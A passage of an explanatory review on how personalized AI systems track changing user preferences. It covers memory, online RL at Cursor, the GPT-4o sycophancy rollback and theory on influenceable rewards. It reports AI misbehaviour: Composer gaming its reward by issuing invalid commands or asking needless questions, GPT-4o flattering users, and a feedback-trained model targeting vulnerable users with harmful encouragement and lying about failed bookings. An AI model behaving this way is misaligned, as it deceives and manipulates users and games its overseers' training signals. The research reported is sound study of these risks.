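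TEPA succeeded 91.0 percent of the time over the whole simulation, compared with 68.6 percent for simple overwriting. Overwriting reached 86.3 percent when Zhou and colleagues gave it the same tests for new entries, so most of the gap came from accepting bad updates, not from losing old values. A chatbot usually has no tasks with known answers for testing a new preference, so it would have to ask the user. Even TEPA did no better overall than having no memory, so this simulation mainly shows how to avoid harm.

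None of these experiments compares memory with adapters on the same changing users. SPRInG comes close, but it measures what its stored texts add to an adapter and doesn't test the texts alone.

### Missed updates and the cost of writing notes

All these policies depend on noticing that something has changed. Users often mention changes in passing, as in HorizonBench, where both retrieval and Mem0 did poorly. Qin and Lu found the same problem with 78 questions about updated facts in ordinary conversations. When their small model recorded current values as the conversations arrived, 33.3 percent of answers about replaced facts were outdated, compared with 23.6 percent when it retrieved the original messages instead. Using a larger model to extract facts lowered the outdated share from 33.3 to 20.4 percent, but the system still often stored one fact under several names, so the old version remained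 active.

The system can also wrongly treat a new message as replacing an earlier one. Removing messages that seemed outdated reduced outdated answers from 23.6 to 10.9 percent. But when Qin and Lu applied the same rule to all 500 questions in the benchmark, overall accuracy fell from 52.6 to 45.6 percent. Answering questions such as how many films someone had watched requires every mention, but the system had treated later mentions as replacements for earlier ones. Similarly, someone who asks for thrillers in March and cookbooks in June may want both.

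Writing notes can also take a lot of compute. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text language models had to read to build notes from 100,000 tokens of conversation. Mem0 required about twice as many tokens as the conversation contained, and A-Mem about 21 times as many. As sessions became longer and covered more topics, Mem0 also stored fewer notes and lost more of the evidence needed to answer questions.

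Cai and colleagues therefore keep the original conversations and search them by topic. This preserves the details from both March and June, and doesn't require a language model to write notes. But the model that answers in July still has to work out which request applies.

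## Deployed systems that learn from their users, and the risk of changing them

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users or stored records. A company with a popular product constantly gets reactions from real people and can train on those reactions within hours, which should make it easier to keep up with changing preferences. But people use the product while it adapts to them, so the company may train on preferences that its own model helped create.

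### Retraining from live use at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company retrains this model using data on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting enough user reactions for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

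Cursor works this quickly because its training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions. Once an update changes the weights, the earlier reactions are to a different model. Working quickly also keeps the feedback recent, so this stage of training, unlike NS-DPO, doesn't need to discount old data.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

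$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That spares people interruptions, but it doesn't show that the remaining suggestions got better. The figures are the company's own, and they don't show whether the model adapted to anyone's changing preferences.

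Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can test and release a new version every five hours. In a comparison conducted with real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

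Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

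Jackson and colleagues argue that fooling real users is harder than gaming a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is easier to meet in programming than in most conversations, because a programmer usually finds out whether the code works. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never learn whether it was good.

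Both posts describe one model trained on everyone's reactions, so a programmer with unusual tastes still gets what suits the majority. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations or types of work, which would in effect sort programmers into preference groups. A programmer who changed jobs or projects could then have an outdated group label.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree with users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on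 Monday.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and a different use of memory. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report results from removing one change at a time, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

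Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user signals. This kind of trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on users' approval, and the training had rewarded answers that users approved of.

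A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Other developers have run into similar trouble with ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of a chatbot in production, tested models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions agreed well with the team's usual reward model, but the team still found them unsuitable as a direct training reward, for several reasons:

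- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. Training on these ratings therefore favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- Approval rates differ between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognizing the task instead of judging the answer.
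- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first bias is a particular problem for tracking drift, because asking the user is one of the better ways to find out whether a preference has changed. Composer instead asked too many questions, so the effect depends on the details of the reward. The *CharacterFlywheel* team now uses its rating models only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers.

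### Whether remembered context makes models more agreeable

OpenAI reported in 2025 that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using the conversation histories of 38 American students who had each made an average of 90 requests to a study chatbot over two weeks.

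The researchers gave five models ten requests for personal advice, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the requests from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority judgment of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

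The models answered with no context, with a participant's past conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model wrote from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
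| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are regression estimates. Because the regression adjusts separately for men and for liberals, these estimates, strictly speaking, describe the eight participants who were neither. The adjustments weren't statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

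Adding unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised sycophancy in three of the models, by 5 to 15 points, so greater sycophancy doesn't show that the models had learned which users like agreement. Participants rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and a better understanding made no significant difference to sycophancy. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

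Political explanations gave a different result. Participants rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Past conversations brought the explanations closer only when the model could infer those views accurately. Ratings differed by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale between models with no understanding of a participant's views and models with a very accurate one. Here the models do seem to have adapted to individuals, but that may not be good for them, since someone may like an explanation of immigration policy that matches her views and learn less from it.

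The study used a simple method to write memory profiles because developers don't make the memory features of commercial chatbots available for this kind of testing. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't become significantly more agreeable, so memory doesn't always have that effect. The researchers didn't examine whether agreeable answers changed the participants.

### Following a preference or causing it

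A programmer who accepts Tab's suggestions for a year may start to write code the way the model does. She then accepts more suggestions, which makes it look as if the model has learned her style. Her feedback can't show which of them adapted to the other.

This remains true even if the system measures preferences perfectly. Let $\theta_t$ be the strength of a user's liking for long answers in week $t$, with 0 meaning that she doesn't care, and let $a_t$ be how strongly the system favours long answers, on the same scale. Suppose her liking changes according to

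$$\theta_{t+1}=k\,\theta_t+c\,a_t$$

where $k$ describes how her taste develops by itself and $c$ is the effect of the answers she receives. A system that adapts perfectly sets $a_t=\theta_t$, which gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=(k+c)\,\theta_t$$

We can now recover only the sum $k+c$ from the records. If $k=1.1$ and $c=0$, her liking grows by 10 percent a week on its own, and the system follows it. If $k=1$ and $c=0.1$, her taste would have stayed the same without the system, which causes all of the growth. In both cases her liking is 2.6 times as strong after ten weeks, and her feedback is identical. Change detection would therefore find a change in both cases, and re-clustering would assign her to the same new group.

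To separate the two cases, the developer has to stop adapting for some randomly chosen users. If these users receive neutral answers, with $a_t=0$, their liking still grows 2.6 times as strong in the first case but doesn't grow in the second. Ordinary records also contain some variation, because real systems adapt imperfectly, but this variation is rarely random. For example, some people get long answers because they ask complicated questions, and their tastes may differ from other people's to begin with.

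In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about biased users. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user notices 90 percent of successes and mistakes 20 percent of failures for successes. If an option succeeds half the time, she treats it exactly as an unbiased user would treat one that succeeds 55 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). However long the observer watches, no method can identify which kind of user she is more accurately than guessing.

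They also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a user already convinced that it works discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. The theorem is about bias and doesn't cover preferences that an AI has changed, so it supports the argument about feedback only by analogy. In both cases, though, the observer has to change what the user experiences to find out why she behaves that way.

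For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to keep a random group of users on a version that doesn't adapt to them. After several months, both groups could choose between the same pairs of answers, with some pairs repeated to measure how consistently people choose. The difference between the groups would estimate the average effect of adaptation, but not how much it had changed any one user. The emotional-support experiments described earlier were too short to show such a lasting effect.

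### Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

Even if a developer knew exactly how a model changes its users, it would still have to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The standard model consists of states of the world $s$, actions $a$, the probabilities with which each action leads to a new state, and a fixed reward function. Theirs adds the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person:

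$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The reward $R_\theta$ depends on the cognitive state, so the same event can be good according to one version of a person and bad according to another. When a system adds up the rewards over $H$ steps, it could use any of these totals:

$$U_{\text{earlier}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0},\qquad U_{\text{current}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t},\qquad U_{\text{later}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

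The first evaluates everything by the person's initial preferences, the second evaluates each moment by her preferences at that moment, and the third evaluates everything by her final preferences.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and would give the first one a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later one a reward of 100. Suppose leaving him alone always has a reward of 0.

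| Whose preferences count | Total after one conspiracy theory | Total after three |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's before he saw any | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | +100 |
| Bob's afterwards | +100 | +300 |

The system should never show the user conspiracy theories if we judge the outcome by his earlier preferences, but showing even one is worthwhile if we judge by his later ones. If we judge each moment by the preferences he has at the time, showing him one is worse than showing none, but showing three is better, because his new enthusiasm makes up for his initial dislike.

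These ways of adding up rewards resemble existing methods. Carroll and colleagues compare the current-preference total to recommender systems that maximize clicks over time. Fitting a reward model once and then training on it for a long time resembles the earlier-preference total. Standard RLHF can resemble the later-preference total, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

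The example also shows a weakness in OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A longer horizon can reveal harm that a short one misses, as in another of the paper's examples, where clickbait gets more clicks today and lowers users' trust in the recommendations later. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from changing someone, as it does with Bob after the third conspiracy theory. Which effect is stronger depends on the product, so a longer horizon isn't a general solution.

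### Models that learned to exploit approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval leads to manipulation in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. It learned different behaviour in each of four situations:

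- When users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed without the user seeing the error, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with them, even on extreme views.

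In a further test, only 2 percent of the users seeking support rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Personalization for approval should be expected to produce this behavior, because total reward is highest when the model gives each kind of user the responses they reward. This targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. In standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as before training.

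The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped making false claims about failed bookings but began steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

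The users in these experiments were simulated, which limits what the results can show about real people. In the third situation, users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, a setup Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. It is the only situation in which the model clearly influenced what users decided to do. In the others, it mostly exploited wishes and blind spots the users already had. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit people than that such training permanently changes people's preferences.

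Later evidence comes from real users. In 2025, GPT-4o became flattering after an update in which its developer added user ratings to the training reward, although other changes may have contributed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as when the assistant confirmed a delusion or wrote all of a user's romantic messages. The most common severe cases were those that could distort beliefs, and they occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

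In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Real users' ratings thus seem to follow the same pattern as the simulated ones. This is only a correlation among people who chose to give ratings, and Sharma and colleagues note that it may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. But they also found users who regretted sending messages the assistant had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the user sent such a message wouldn't reflect that regret.

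### Why refusing to adapt isn't neutral

One response to these risks is to stop adapting and keep to the preferences a user had at the start. Carroll and colleagues reply that this also imposes a choice. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, but would return to his old self if the system left him alone. A system that serves his recorded preferences prevents this by continuing to show him conspiracy theories, a result they call "reward lock-in". Recording his preferences again every month wouldn't necessarily help, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

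An outdated group label has a similar but milder effect. If a programmer keeps getting beginner's explanations because she once asked for them, the system is putting her past wishes ahead of her present ones, even though nobody decided that it should.

Sometimes both sets of wishes have a reasonable claim. Another of the paper's examples is Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it respects her earlier wish but goes against her current one.

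Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for a system in such situations and find that each either allows questionable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest aim permits only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard. A complete ban on influence would also rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, which are useful largely because they change people.

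### Resetting, editing and opting out

If no formula can settle which preferences should count, developers can leave more of the decision to users. In 2025, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions, which let users tell ChatGPT how to behave, and promised a choice of personalities. Jain and colleagues suggest several other measures, which they didn't test. A system could display the memory profile at the top of the chat, show which details influenced an answer, and let users turn personalization down. It could also compare its personalized answer with one written without context, to detect when it has become too agreeable.

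Their results give some indirect support for an option to turn memory off, since memory profiles made three of the five models more sycophantic. But turning memory off can't make a model less sycophantic than it was to begin with, and GPT-4.1 Mini usually gave sycophantic advice even without context. Custom instructions may also have drawbacks. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who tried to reduce flattery this way had the impression that it made the model less intelligent.

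Resetting a user's memory removes outdated notes, but it doesn't undo changes to the weights that all users share, or changes in the user. If Bob deletes his history after becoming a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask for conspiracy theories again, and the system will soon have the same record of him. Editing the notes has a similar limit, because he would correct them to match his current preferences. Opting out from the start would protect him from this kind of adaptation, but it wouldn't tell the developer much about how adaptation affects other people, because those who opt out probably differ from those who don't.

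Dated notes could also help here. When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant could remind her that in January she asked it to refuse such requests, and ask whether she still wants that. She might dismiss the reminder because she is hungry, so the assistant could ask again the next day.
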